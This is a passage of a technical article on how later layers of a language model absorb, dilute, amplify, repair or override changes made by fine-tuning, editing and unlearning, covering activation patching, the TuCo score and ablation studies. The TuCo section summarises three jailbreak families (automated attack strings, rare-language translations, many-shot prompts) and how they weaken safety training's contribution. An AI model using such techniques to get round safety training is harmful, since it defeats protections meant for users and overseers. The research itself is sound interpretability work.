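# How later layers absorb or amplify the changes that fine-tuning makes in a language model

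## What fine-tuning changes, and what the layers above can do with it

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or work in a specialist field. Two narrower methods also change a trained model's weights (the numbers it learns). Knowledge editing replaces a single fact, and unlearning aims to remove a whole body of knowledge. All three methods act on a stack of layers, and only the top of the stack produces output. If training changes layer 10 of a 32-layer model, the effect passes through 22 more layers before it can change a word of the output. Those layers can shrink the effect, enlarge it or bring back the old answer by another route.

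### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Write h_l for the vector at one token position as it enters layer l, and f_l for what layer l computes from it. Then

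h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Because every layer follows this rule, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the output of every layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it by addition, and the stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer writes therefore stays there unless a later layer writes its opposite.

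Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. A head moves information between tokens: it takes something from the stream at one position and writes it into the stream at another. The second part is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set the steps out as follows, with the other token positions left implicit:

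a_l = Attention(Norm(h_l))

m_l = MLP(Norm(h_l + a_l))

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Each part of the layer receives the direction of the stream but hardly any information about its length, and its output is added back to the stream without being normalised. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) points out that a layer therefore adds nearly the same vector to two streams that point the same way but differ in length, which changes the direction of the short stream a lot and that of the long one hardly at all.

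After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Paris" exceeds the logit for "Rome" by 1, "Paris" is about 2.7 times as probable. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring the logit difference because the stream is a sum, so each component adds to the difference separately, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

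### From a changed weight to a changed input

In full fine-tuning, every weight may move. Training starts from the original values and takes many small steps, each of which makes the desired answers a little more probable. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes an original weight matrix W0 and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds, so that an input x now gives

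W0 x + B A x

The inner dimension of the product, its rank, can be very small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, a rank of 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original, and after training the developer can add BA into W0 and discard the adapter. The low rank also limits what the adapter can add to that matrix's output. With a rank of 4, every addition is a combination of the same four directions.

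Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 10. The original and fine-tuned models compute the same thing below that layer. Layer 10 then adds a different vector to the residual stream, and the difference is the perturbation, d. Layer 11 has its old weights, but it receives h_11 + d instead of h_11, so its output changes too. Layer 12 receives d plus the change in layer 11's output, and so on to the top. Attention heads also carry the perturbation to later tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning alters many layers, so each layer's output changes both because its input changed and because its own weights changed. A simple formula can separate these two effects.

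Whether d grows as it passes up through the layers has to be measured, because mathematics alone does not settle it. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper on unlearning in models that process images and text, assigns each layer a constant that caps how much the layer can multiply a change in its input. A cap of 1.1 at every layer would allow the change to grow seventeen-fold over thirty layers, but it would also allow the change to vanish.

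### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers have two basic methods, and both interfere with a running model. One is ablation, in which they replace the output of a component (a head, an MLP or a whole layer) with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on some other text, and observe what the model loses.

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first and saves its internal vectors, then runs the second but overwrites one vector, say the output of the MLP in layer 10, with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that MLP carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information is. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language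 Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) express the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs, which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the first run's answer completely. A variant called cross-model patching is useful for studying fine-tuning. Both runs use the same prompt, and the vector is copied between the original model and its fine-tuned version.

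In both procedures, the layers above the intervention can still respond to it, so the measured result is a total effect. It includes the component's direct effect, which is what the component itself adds to a logit through the residual stream, and the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. The total and direct effects can differ widely. For example, if two heads can each supply an answer but the second becomes active only when the first fails, removing the first will make it seem unimportant.

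### Five things that can happen to a change

In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and fine-tuning has made layer 10 write an extra vector of length 1 in a direction that favours "Rome". The stream at that point has length 10. If the stream kept that length and nothing else happened, the extra vector would raise the logit for "Rome" by 1.

*Absorption* means that the layers above change their outputs in a way that offsets the perturbation, so it shrinks in absolute size. Because its input has changed, layer 11 writes 0.5 less in the "Rome" direction than it used to, and layer 12 writes a further 0.3 less. A vector of length 0.2 remains, which raises the "Rome" logit by 0.2.

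In *dilution*, the layers above write the same vectors they would have written without the perturbation, and the additional vector reaches the top with its length of 1 intact. But those writes lengthen the stream from 10 to 50. The final normalisation divides by the length, so the vector has a fifth of the effect it would have had at layer 10, and "Rome" again gains 0.2 logits. The output is the same as under absorption, but the remedy may differ. Under dilution, the effect of a write grows in proportion to its size, whereas layers that counteract a write may counteract a larger one more strongly.

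In *amplification*, the layers above increase the perturbation or its effect on the output. Suppose layer 11 responds to the new vector by writing 3 units in a perpendicular direction that raises the "Rome" logit just as much per unit. The perturbation then has length 3.2 (the square root of 1 + 9), and the "Rome" logit rises by 4 in total. The effect can also grow without the perturbation getting longer. If a later layer cancelled the original vector and wrote one of equal length in a direction to which the "Rome" logit is three times as sensitive, the effect would triple.

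In *self-repair*, the rest of the model compensates for a component that has been removed. For example, layer 10 writes a vector of length 1 that adds 1 to the logit for "Paris". When a researcher ablates that vector, a head in layer 14 that used to contribute little writes 0.7 units in the same direction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described this kind of compensation between attention layers, and Heimersheim and Nanda quote 0.7 as the share restored. Self-repair can look like absorption, but it is defined by its effect on the output. If the head had written its 0.7 units in a perpendicular direction that also favours "Paris", the logit could have recovered just as much, but the stream would have ended up 1.2 units from its original state, further than the 1 unit caused by the ablation alone. Some repair happens without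 any later component changing its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to the final normalisation, which can divide by a smaller number once a component is gone, so that the remaining components count for more.

The last case is *override*. The old computation still writes 1 unit in favour of "Paris", but the fine-tuned layer writes 3 units in favour of "Rome", so the model outputs "Rome". The layers above need not have reacted, and removing the new write brings "Paris" back. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and MEMIT, two well-known methods for editing facts, work roughly this way: the original facts remain encoded in the model, but the edit draws attention so strongly that they do not surface. Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally suppress old facts in a similar way. In an experiment from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*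 (2026), a model taught new facts fell to 17 per cent accuracy on its old ones, and removing one shared part of the weight update restored accuracy to 100 per cent.

A real change will usually undergo several of these at once, because it has components in many directions and later layers may treat them differently.

### How layers differ with depth

The residual stream vector normally gets longer from layer to layer. Figliolia and Millidge explain this geometrically. Adding a vector at right angles to another produces a longer one, so even writes unrelated to the stream's current contents lengthen it, and only writes that consistently opposed those contents would prevent the growth. A late layer could compensate by writing longer vectors, but normalisation fixes the size of its input, so it would need larger weights, which training usually penalises. The same write therefore tends to have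 less effect when the stream it is added to is longer.

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaces the plain sum with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs to reduce dilution, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adopts a version of this design. The formula for h_(l+1) no longer holds in such models, and the effect of a perturbation depends on the learned weights as well as the length of the stream.

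In conventional models the decline is abrupt. Csordás and colleagues used ten school mathematics problems to compare the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the length of the stream itself in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The direction of the added vectors changed at about the same depth. Much of the first half added vectors that opposed the stream's existing contents, which suggests erasure, while the second half mostly strengthened what was already there. This measure of direction is crude, because a layer that erases one thing while adding another registers only as erasing.

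Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared each layer's write with that of the layer directly below. In five of seven model families the two partly opposed each other, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network, with an average cosine similarity of about -0.2. For two writes of equal length, that means the upper layer cancels a fifth of the lower one's write. When the researchers altered the strength of the lower write, the opposition changed with it. The upper layer cancelled some directions in full and reinforced a smaller set of others. Because this happens on ordinary text in unedited models, most of these models already contain something that could absorb a change before anyone fine-tunes them, but the finding doesn't show whether it treats a fine-tuned write the same way as an original one. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't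 show this pattern, so results from GPT-2, which is often used for small experiments, may not carry over to the other families.

Although the upper layers' writes are small, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model still affects the prediction, while disturbing the other layers little. Each state of the stream contains all the earlier ones, so a close resemblance between the stream at one layer and at the next doesn't show that little has happened in between. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) devised a score for the number of distinct states that a stream passes through, and proved that the score stays below 2 however deep the model is, even when every layer writes something unrelated to all the others.

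### The practical question

Someone who has edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome needs to know whether the edit holds when the wording changes, whether it has altered anything else, and whether the model can still compute the old answer. The training prompts provide little evidence on these questions. Training adjusted the weights with the upper layers in place until the model gave the intended answer, so on those prompts the change already overcomes any absorption by those layers. When the same question appears in another language or in the middle of a long document, the upper layers receive different input and may cancel the edit. They may also amplify it on prompts about other landmarks, so that the model places the Louvre in Rome too. Or the edit may work on every prompt by overriding the old answer, which leaves the computation for "Paris" intact and recoverable by removing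 the new signal.

Fine-tuned models can give the same outputs but compute them differently. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) trained pairs of LoRA adapters to give identical answers in four formats. One adapter in each pair learned to choose the format from an ordinary instruction, the other from a made-up code. Both produced the requested format at least 99.8 per cent of the time on new examples. Zhou then used cross-model patching to run each fine-tuned model's upper layers on the output of the original model's lower layers. The upper layers of the models trained on made-up codes depended much more on their own fine-tuned lower layers, by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

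## Measuring the change layer by layer

To see how the upper layers affect a change, a researcher runs the base model and its fine-tuned version on the same tokens and saves the residual stream as it enters each layer. The tokens must match exactly, including any formatting markers that a chat model uses. If each model generated its own continuation, the texts would soon differ, and the vectors would then differ because of the words as well as the weights. Zhou let both models generate only until their most likely next tokens first differed and measured there, where the preceding text is still identical. These positions are not typical, since the effect Zhou measured was only 56 per cent as large at random later disagreements in the same outputs.

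Subtracting the base model's vector from the fine-tuned model's gives the perturbation at every layer:

d_l = h_l(ft) - h_l(base)

If fine-tuning doesn't change the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), d starts at zero. Explaining why d grows or shrinks after that is harder.

### Reactions and new writes

In both models, each layer adds its output to the stream. Subtracting one model's update from the other's gives

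d_(l+1) = d_l + f_ft(h_ft) - f_base(h_base)

where h_ft and h_base are the streams entering layer l, at all positions, because attention also reads earlier tokens. To separate the effect of the changed input from that of the changed weights, add and subtract a third quantity, f_base(h_ft), which is what the base model's layer writes when it receives the fine-tuned model's stream:

d_(l+1) = d_l + reaction + new write

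reaction = f_base(h_ft) - f_base(h_base)

new write = f_ft(h_ft) - f_base(h_ft)

The reaction is the change in a base layer's output when it receives the fine-tuned stream instead of the base stream, and the new write is the further change when the fine-tuned weights replace the base weights on that same input. This split is exact, but it requires f_base(h_ft), which neither model computes in an ordinary run, so the researcher has to feed the saved fine-tuned stream to each base layer separately. Wu (2026) derives the same split in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* but could not apply it, because Wu had saved each layer's input and output without running this extra pass.

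Only the reaction can show absorption or amplification. Its component along d, as a fraction of d, is

(reaction · d_l) / (d_l · d_l)

A value of -0.1 means that the layer cancels a tenth of d, the perturbation reaching it. The rest of the layer's reaction is perpendicular to d and can only add length. If a layer cancels a tenth of d but also adds a perpendicular vector half as long as d, the perturbation still grows, to 1.03 times its original length. Whether -0.1 is large also depends on how the layer reacts to a random vector of the same size.

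Suppose an edit changes only layer 10, making it write an extra vector of length 1. Layers 11 and up keep their original weights, so their new write is zero and d changes only through the reaction. If each layer's reaction is -10 per cent of the d that reaches it, the length of d after ten layers is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. If the reaction is +10 per cent, the length is about 2.6, more than seven times as much.

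Now suppose fine-tuning has changed all of these layers. Each still cancels 10 per cent of what reaches it, but its new weights also add 0.2 units in the same direction. After ten layers, the length of d has grown from 1 to 1.65. A plot of this length would rise at every layer and look like amplification, even though each one absorbed part of the change.

Published curves of change against depth have this ambiguity. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, ran 240 fine-tuning experiments on 15 models, and in 189 of the 190 standard runs the change increased towards the output. Upper layers usually receive larger weight updates, so Billa also rescaled each layer's update to the same fraction of its weights. For ordinary next-word training, this made GPT-2's slope steeper (from 0.51 to 0.61) but removed the slope in the small model Pythia-160m (from 0.13 to 0.00). The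 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia did have a slope under this control. In some models, therefore, the rise comes largely from how far training moved each layer's weights. The control still doesn't separate reactions from new writes, because weight changes of equal size can produce writes of different sizes.

Wu also gives a mirror image of the identity, which measures what the new weights write when given the base model's stream, and then how they respond to the changed stream. It is equally exact, but describes the response of the retrained layers instead of the original ones. The two versions disagree when what a retrained layer writes depends on whether the layers below it are retrained too. When only one layer is edited, they agree for the layers above it.

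### TuCo

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, compute one of the two terms. They run the fine-tuned model, save its stream and pass it to each layer of the base model. They call the base layer's output the pre-training component, PTC, and whatever the fine-tuned layer writes beyond that the fine-tuning component, FTC:

PTC_l = f_base(h_ft)

FTC_l = f_ft(h_ft) - f_base(h_ft)

FTC is the new write. PTC combines the reaction with everything the base layer would have written anyway, so to isolate the reaction, a researcher also has to run the base model by itself and subtract f_base(h_base) from PTC.

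The score, short for Tuning Contribution, adds up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt and compares the totals:

TuCo = ||sum of FTC|| / (||sum of PTC|| + ||sum of FTC||)

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. TuCo ranges from 0 to 1 and takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs of the model.

An example in the paper's appendix shows why comparing the models' final vectors is not enough to measure what fine-tuning changed. In a two-layer model, the base version's first layer writes a vector h, and its second layer writes a copy of whatever it receives, so the stream ends at 2h. The fine-tuned version writes 2h in the first layer and nothing in the second, so it also ends at 2h. After the first layer, the perturbation is h. The original second layer would have amplified it to 2h, because on receiving 2h it would have written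 2h instead of h. Fine-tuning changes the second layer's write by -2h, which cancels the perturbation, although the final vectors alone could suggest that the original layer absorbed it. TuCo is 1/4 in this example, while the difference between the final vectors is zero.

Nuti and colleagues also prove a bound on how far apart the final vectors can be:

||h_L(ft) - h_L(base)|| ≤ L M (1 + B)^L β / (1 - β)

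L is the number of layers, M is the largest output a base layer can produce, and B is a cap on how strongly a base layer's output can respond to a change in its input. β is the largest value that the ratio FTC / (FTC + PTC) reaches as the sums accumulate through the layers. If β is small enough, the two models must end up close together. But with 32 layers, a B of 0.1 and a β of 0.05, the bound is about 36M, more than the 32M that all the base layers could write in total, so the guarantee is weak for deep models. It also doesn't cover TuCo, which uses the ratio after the last layer instead of the largest one. That final ratio can miss changes, because two new writes that cancel each other contribute nothing to the final sum, even though the layers between them may have reacted to the first.

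The experimental evidence is stronger than the bound. The researchers multiplied FTC by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer. They chose the factor for each task using some of the questions and tested it on the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, this significantly improved accuracy on 71 per cent of the tasks, with average gains of 1.03 to 2.69 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions about 23 traits and opinions, a factor chosen to reduce agreement lowered it by 2.8 to 25.2 points, depending on the model. The upper layers could still respond to the change in all of these runs, so the new writes evidently still affected the answers after any absorption.

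TuCo also separated chat prompts from ordinary web text. In eight of nine models, a random chat prompt scored higher than a random piece of web text at least 89 per cent of the time. The exception was Zephyr Gemma, at 63 per cent.

Nuti and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak, prompts that get round a model's safety training: strings found by automated search, translations into languages that are rare on the web, and long series of examples. All three generally lowered TuCo, but rarer languages did not always lower it more. In Gemma 7B, Japanese versions of harmful requests mostly scored lower than Swahili and Malayalam versions, although Japanese is far more common online. TuCo was also lower on prompts that got past a model's refusals than on those that did not. When one prompt of each kind was compared, the successful one had the lower TuCo between 83 and 94 per cent of the time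 in four of six models, but only 66 per cent in Vicuna 13B and 51 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where hardly any attack worked. The comparison group included harmless prompts, so these figures partly reflect the difference between an attack and an ordinary question.

A low TuCo means that the new weights wrote little compared with the old ones, either because the prompt didn't trigger them or because the old ones wrote more. The drop doesn't show that the original layers absorbed the new writes, because TuCo counts those layers' reaction as part of pre-training.

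### Choosing what to measure

Different ways of summarising a perturbation can disagree. The invented example below starts with a stream of length 10 and a perturbation of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine is between the base and fine-tuned streams, and the projection is the share of the original perturbation that remains along its original direction.

| What the layers above do | Length of stream | Length of d | Cosine | Projection |
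|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 5 | 0.89 | 100% |
| Dilute it | 50 | 5 | 0.995 | 100% |
| Absorb it | 10 | 1 | 0.995 | 20% |
| Cancel it and write an equal vector in a new direction | 10 | 5 | 0.89 | 0% |

The cosine returns towards 1 under dilution exactly as it does under absorption. Dividing the length of d by the length of the stream has the same weakness, as a formula from Wu shows. If ρ is the length of the fine-tuned stream divided by that of the base stream, and c is their cosine, then

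||d||² / ||h_base||² = (ρ - 1)² + 2ρ(1 - c)

The first term comes from a change in length and the second from a change in direction, but both are measured relative to the stream's length, which usually grows from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL. At that rate the stream becomes nearly five times as long, so a perturbation that no layer changed would shrink to about a fifth of its original size relative to the stream. However, the stream gets shorter in parts of some models from the research group EleutherAI.

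The projection avoids this problem. If v is the vector first added to the stream, the projection at layer l is

(d_l · v) / (v · v)

The formula doesn't include stream growth, so the value falls only if some layer writes less along v in the changed run than in the original one. A falling projection therefore means that layers wrote against the change. If fine-tuning also changed those layers' weights, the opposing write may come from the new weights rather than from a reaction to the change. As the last row of the table shows, a projection of zero doesn't prove that the perturbation is gone, because the length of d has to fall as well.

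In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tracked it across layers. The cosine returned towards 1 and the projection on the added direction decayed, so dilution alone cannot explain the recovery. However, they added the vector by hand, and later layers may respond differently to changes made by fine-tuning.

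Some researchers project the whole residual stream onto v instead of the difference between two runs. That projection can shrink because of writes that would have happened anyway. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. In their four-layer model, six heads in one layer together removed about 91 per cent of an earlier head's output. When they kept that output out of the six heads' value inputs, 91 per cent of it remained after the layer, compared with 12 per cent normally, so most of the cancellation was a response to the earlier head's write.

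Other measures ignore rotation. CKA, a common similarity score for two sets of vectors, does not change if the whole set rotates or if every vector grows by the same factor. Billa's main measure, Procrustes distance, rotates one set to fit the other before comparing them. These scores are useful for comparing models with unrelated internal coordinates. When comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, they can miss a change that matters, because rotating the residual stream changes the logits if the output matrix stays fixed.

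For the practical question of whether an edit holds, the effect on the output matters most. With a fixed output matrix, Wu shows that the gap between the logits of tokens y and c changes by exactly

(u_y - u_c) · e

where u_y and u_c are the matrix rows for the two tokens and e is the perturbation in the vector that reaches the matrix, after the final normalisation. A large perturbation at right angles to u_y - u_c leaves that gap unchanged, while a small one along it can reverse the answer. The choice of prompts matters too. When Wu trained a model on seven tasks in turn, its forgetting of a task followed the size of the perturbation on that task's own prompts (a rank correlation of 0.85), not the size on general maths and code.

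A change that affects the output may still not be specific to the behavior being tested. Hahami and colleagues asked the model whether it had noticed an added vector, and a strong vector at the first layer raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19. The same vector raised it by 3.22 on unrelated factual questions whose correct answer was no, so the model had become more inclined to say yes whatever the question. Tests of an edit need control questions for the same reason.

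The depth at which a change appears strongest depends on the measure. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared base and fine-tuned versions of two small models at four depths. When the researchers converted the difference in activations into tokens, the tokens were most relevant to the training topic at the last layer. Steering the model's writing by adding the difference to the residual stream worked best at the middle layer.

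### Copying activations between models

Cross-model patching directly measures the effect on the output. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), the method locates where a behaviour begins to affect the output, which may be well above the layers whose weights produced the behaviour.

Zhou's version splits both models at the same depth and tests all four combinations of lower and upper layers. Running the base model's upper layers on the fine-tuned lower layers measures, in logits, how the upper layers react to the changes below. Running the fine-tuned upper layers on the base model's lower layers shows whether they work without the fine-tuned lower layers. For OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, swapping in the fine-tuned upper layers raised the preferred token by 3.43 logits when the lower layers were the base model's and by 3.28 when they were OpenMath2's. Across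 five instruction-tuned models, the same swap raised it by an average of 0.76 logits with the base model's lower layers and 2.44 with the fine-tuned ones, so those upper layers depended heavily on the fine-tuned layers below.

All of this assumes that a given direction has the same meaning in both models. The assumption is reasonable because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. If it is false, the copied vector has a different meaning in the layers that receive it, and the researcher may mistake the resulting error for absorption.

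Zhou checked for one such failure by finding the rotation that best aligned the two models on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half. The average difference between the two kinds of stream was 1.609 logits before the alignment and 1.615 after it. This rules out a single rotation of the whole space, but not a shift in a few directions that matter for one behaviour. Copying a model's own stream back into itself reproduced its logits exactly, but this tests only the code.

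The assumption is less safe for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. In a comparison of reinforcement-learning runs, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far and left the embedding, normalisation and output weights identical to the base model's. Full fine-tuning changed all three, so the perturbation no longer starts at zero, and the researcher has to decide which model's final normalisation and output matrix to use. The choice made little difference in Zhou's five pairs (1.68 logits with the fine-tuned model's, 1.70 with the base model's). Full fine-tuning can also leave the weights close to the base model's. In *What Broke & Why*, no single weight moved by as much as 1 per cent of the base weights' standard deviation. Long further training on new data, or a changed vocabulary, is more likely to break the correspondence between the two models.

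Even with shared coordinates, the upper layers receive a combination of inputs that never occurs in normal use. A patch may fail because that combination is unfamiliar rather than because of a real dependence on the lower layers.

The amount copied also limits what a patch can show. Within a single model, replacing the stream at every position reproduces the donor run exactly, whatever the layer, because everything above depends only on that stream. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore patches only the last position before the model's choice. Between two models, the layers above the patch keep the receiving model's weights, but fewer of these layers remain as the patch moves up. After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix are left. If the models share these, as they do after typical LoRA training, the patched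 run must give the donor's logits, and the patch closes the whole gap between the two unpatched runs. The share of the gap closed would therefore climb towards 1 near the top for any such pair of models, so the climb is not evidence that fine-tuning acted there. The same caution applies to the Unlearning Depth Score, which uses patching to test whether unlearning removed knowledge.

Copying only part of the stream can show where in it the change lies. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) replaced the base model's stream at layer 18 with the fine-tuned model's values, but only along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. This recovered 91 to 94 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. Copying only the coordinates in a plane that the researchers had singled out for study raised accuracy by just one point, from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. The base model's upper layers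 could therefore use nearly all of what fine-tuning had changed below them, but hardly any of that change lay in the plane.

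## Using ablation to detect compensation, and ruling out false signs of it

Cross-model patching measures how much the upper layers depend on a change below them, but it doesn't identify the components that respond. Most evidence about those components comes from ablation within a single model. The researcher measures what a component contributes to the output, removes it, and checks whether the output falls by that amount. If it falls by less, a later component may have compensated. But the output can also fall by less for other reasons, and in some of those cases nothing has restored the lost contribution.

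### Measuring self-repair

The first step is to compute the component's direct effect on a token's logit: its own output multiplied by that token's row of the output matrix, divided by the scale that the final normalisation used on that prompt. The researcher then ablates the component, lets every later layer run as usual and records the new logit. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

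self-repair = Δlogit - ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. The researcher replaces its output with the head's output on an unrelated text, which carries no useful information about this prompt. The head's direct effect drops to about zero, so ΔDE is -0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has made up three-fifths of the loss.

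A negative result for a head that was helping means that the logit fell by more than the head's own contribution, because later components depended on its output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Breakage and repair can occur together, and the formula gives only their sum. If some later components contribute 0.4 less because their input is worse and others contribute 0.7 more, the result is again 0.3.

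The method also works poorly for early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating these layers had large total effects, but the layers had almost no direct effect because they prepare information for later layers. Subtracting a direct effect near zero reveals little about how much of the damage later layers repaired.

### From backup heads to ordinary text

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across compensation while studying how GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, completes sentences about two people. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop together, John hands someone a drink, and the text stops just before that person's name. The model's logit for the right name, here "Mary", was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name. Three heads in the upper layers, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When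 the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

Other heads had compensated for the ablated ones. Wang and colleagues identified the eight with the largest direct influence in the ablated model and called them backup name movers. Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Two had copied both names about equally, and the other two had mostly copied the wrong one.

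The same model has heads that lower the logit of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

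Copy suppression produces self-repair because the suppressing head's attention depends on what the stream already predicts. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from the logit for that name. Two such heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task. The backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending more to a name once the name movers stop copying it. It is less clear what they detect, because most of them hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed the part of their input that directly favours "Mary".

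McGrath and colleagues looked for the effect in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated each attention layer and each MLP in turn, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. In their examples, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, such as the one in layer 18, while the other attention layers barely changed. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of whichever token is leading, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLPs lowering the leading logit less, and the size of the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in the response.

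These tests of self-repair all used narrow sets of prompts, with only the two-name task for GPT-2 Small and only factual statements for Chinchilla. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads over a million tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text, and repeated the test in several model families. They focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head contributed most, to avoid averaging over text where it does nothing. Many heads in the later layers showed repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. For some heads, the direct effect didn't predict the loss at all. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

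### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues returned to the two-name task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) and separated the repair into its sources. They found repair in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated heads that retrieve the right name until the direct contribution had fallen by about 0.8 logits. The table shows, in logits, what offset that loss on 2,000 new prompts. A negative number in the last column means the model preferred the right name more strongly after the ablation than before.

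| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost | Less copy suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Final normalisation | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | -0.01 | 0.12 | -0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | -0.05 | 1.11 | -0.09 | 0.05 | -0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | -0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
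| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss, and the three larger ones for between a third and a half of it. In the 410M model, the repair came mostly from copy-suppression heads, while in the 1B model a single backup head supplied at least 90 per cent of the positive response from other heads.

The decline with size is partly because the larger model has less suppression to release. On undamaged prompts, copy suppression takes about 1.1 logits off the right name in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models become too confident about the name in their middle layers and correct this later, while large ones need less correction. However, the excess confidence appears when they compare the two names but not when they compare the right name with the average of all other tokens.

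The small figure for other heads in the 12B model is misleading. The researchers picked the 34 heads that accounted for most of the positive response and held them at their original outputs, so they could not respond to the damage. The loss grew by 0.30 logits, about four times the net contribution of 0.07 in the table. Other heads may have had the opposite effect, although Gupta and colleagues did not test this. A self-repair score near zero is therefore poor evidence that the later layers did not respond to a change.

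### Apparent repair from normalisation

Some repair comes from the final normalisation alone, because removing a head usually shortens the stream and so lowers the scale by which the model divides it. If S is the scale before the ablation and S' the scale after it, and no later component reacts, Rushing and Nanda show that

Δlogit = (S/S' - 1) × logit + (S/S') × ΔDE

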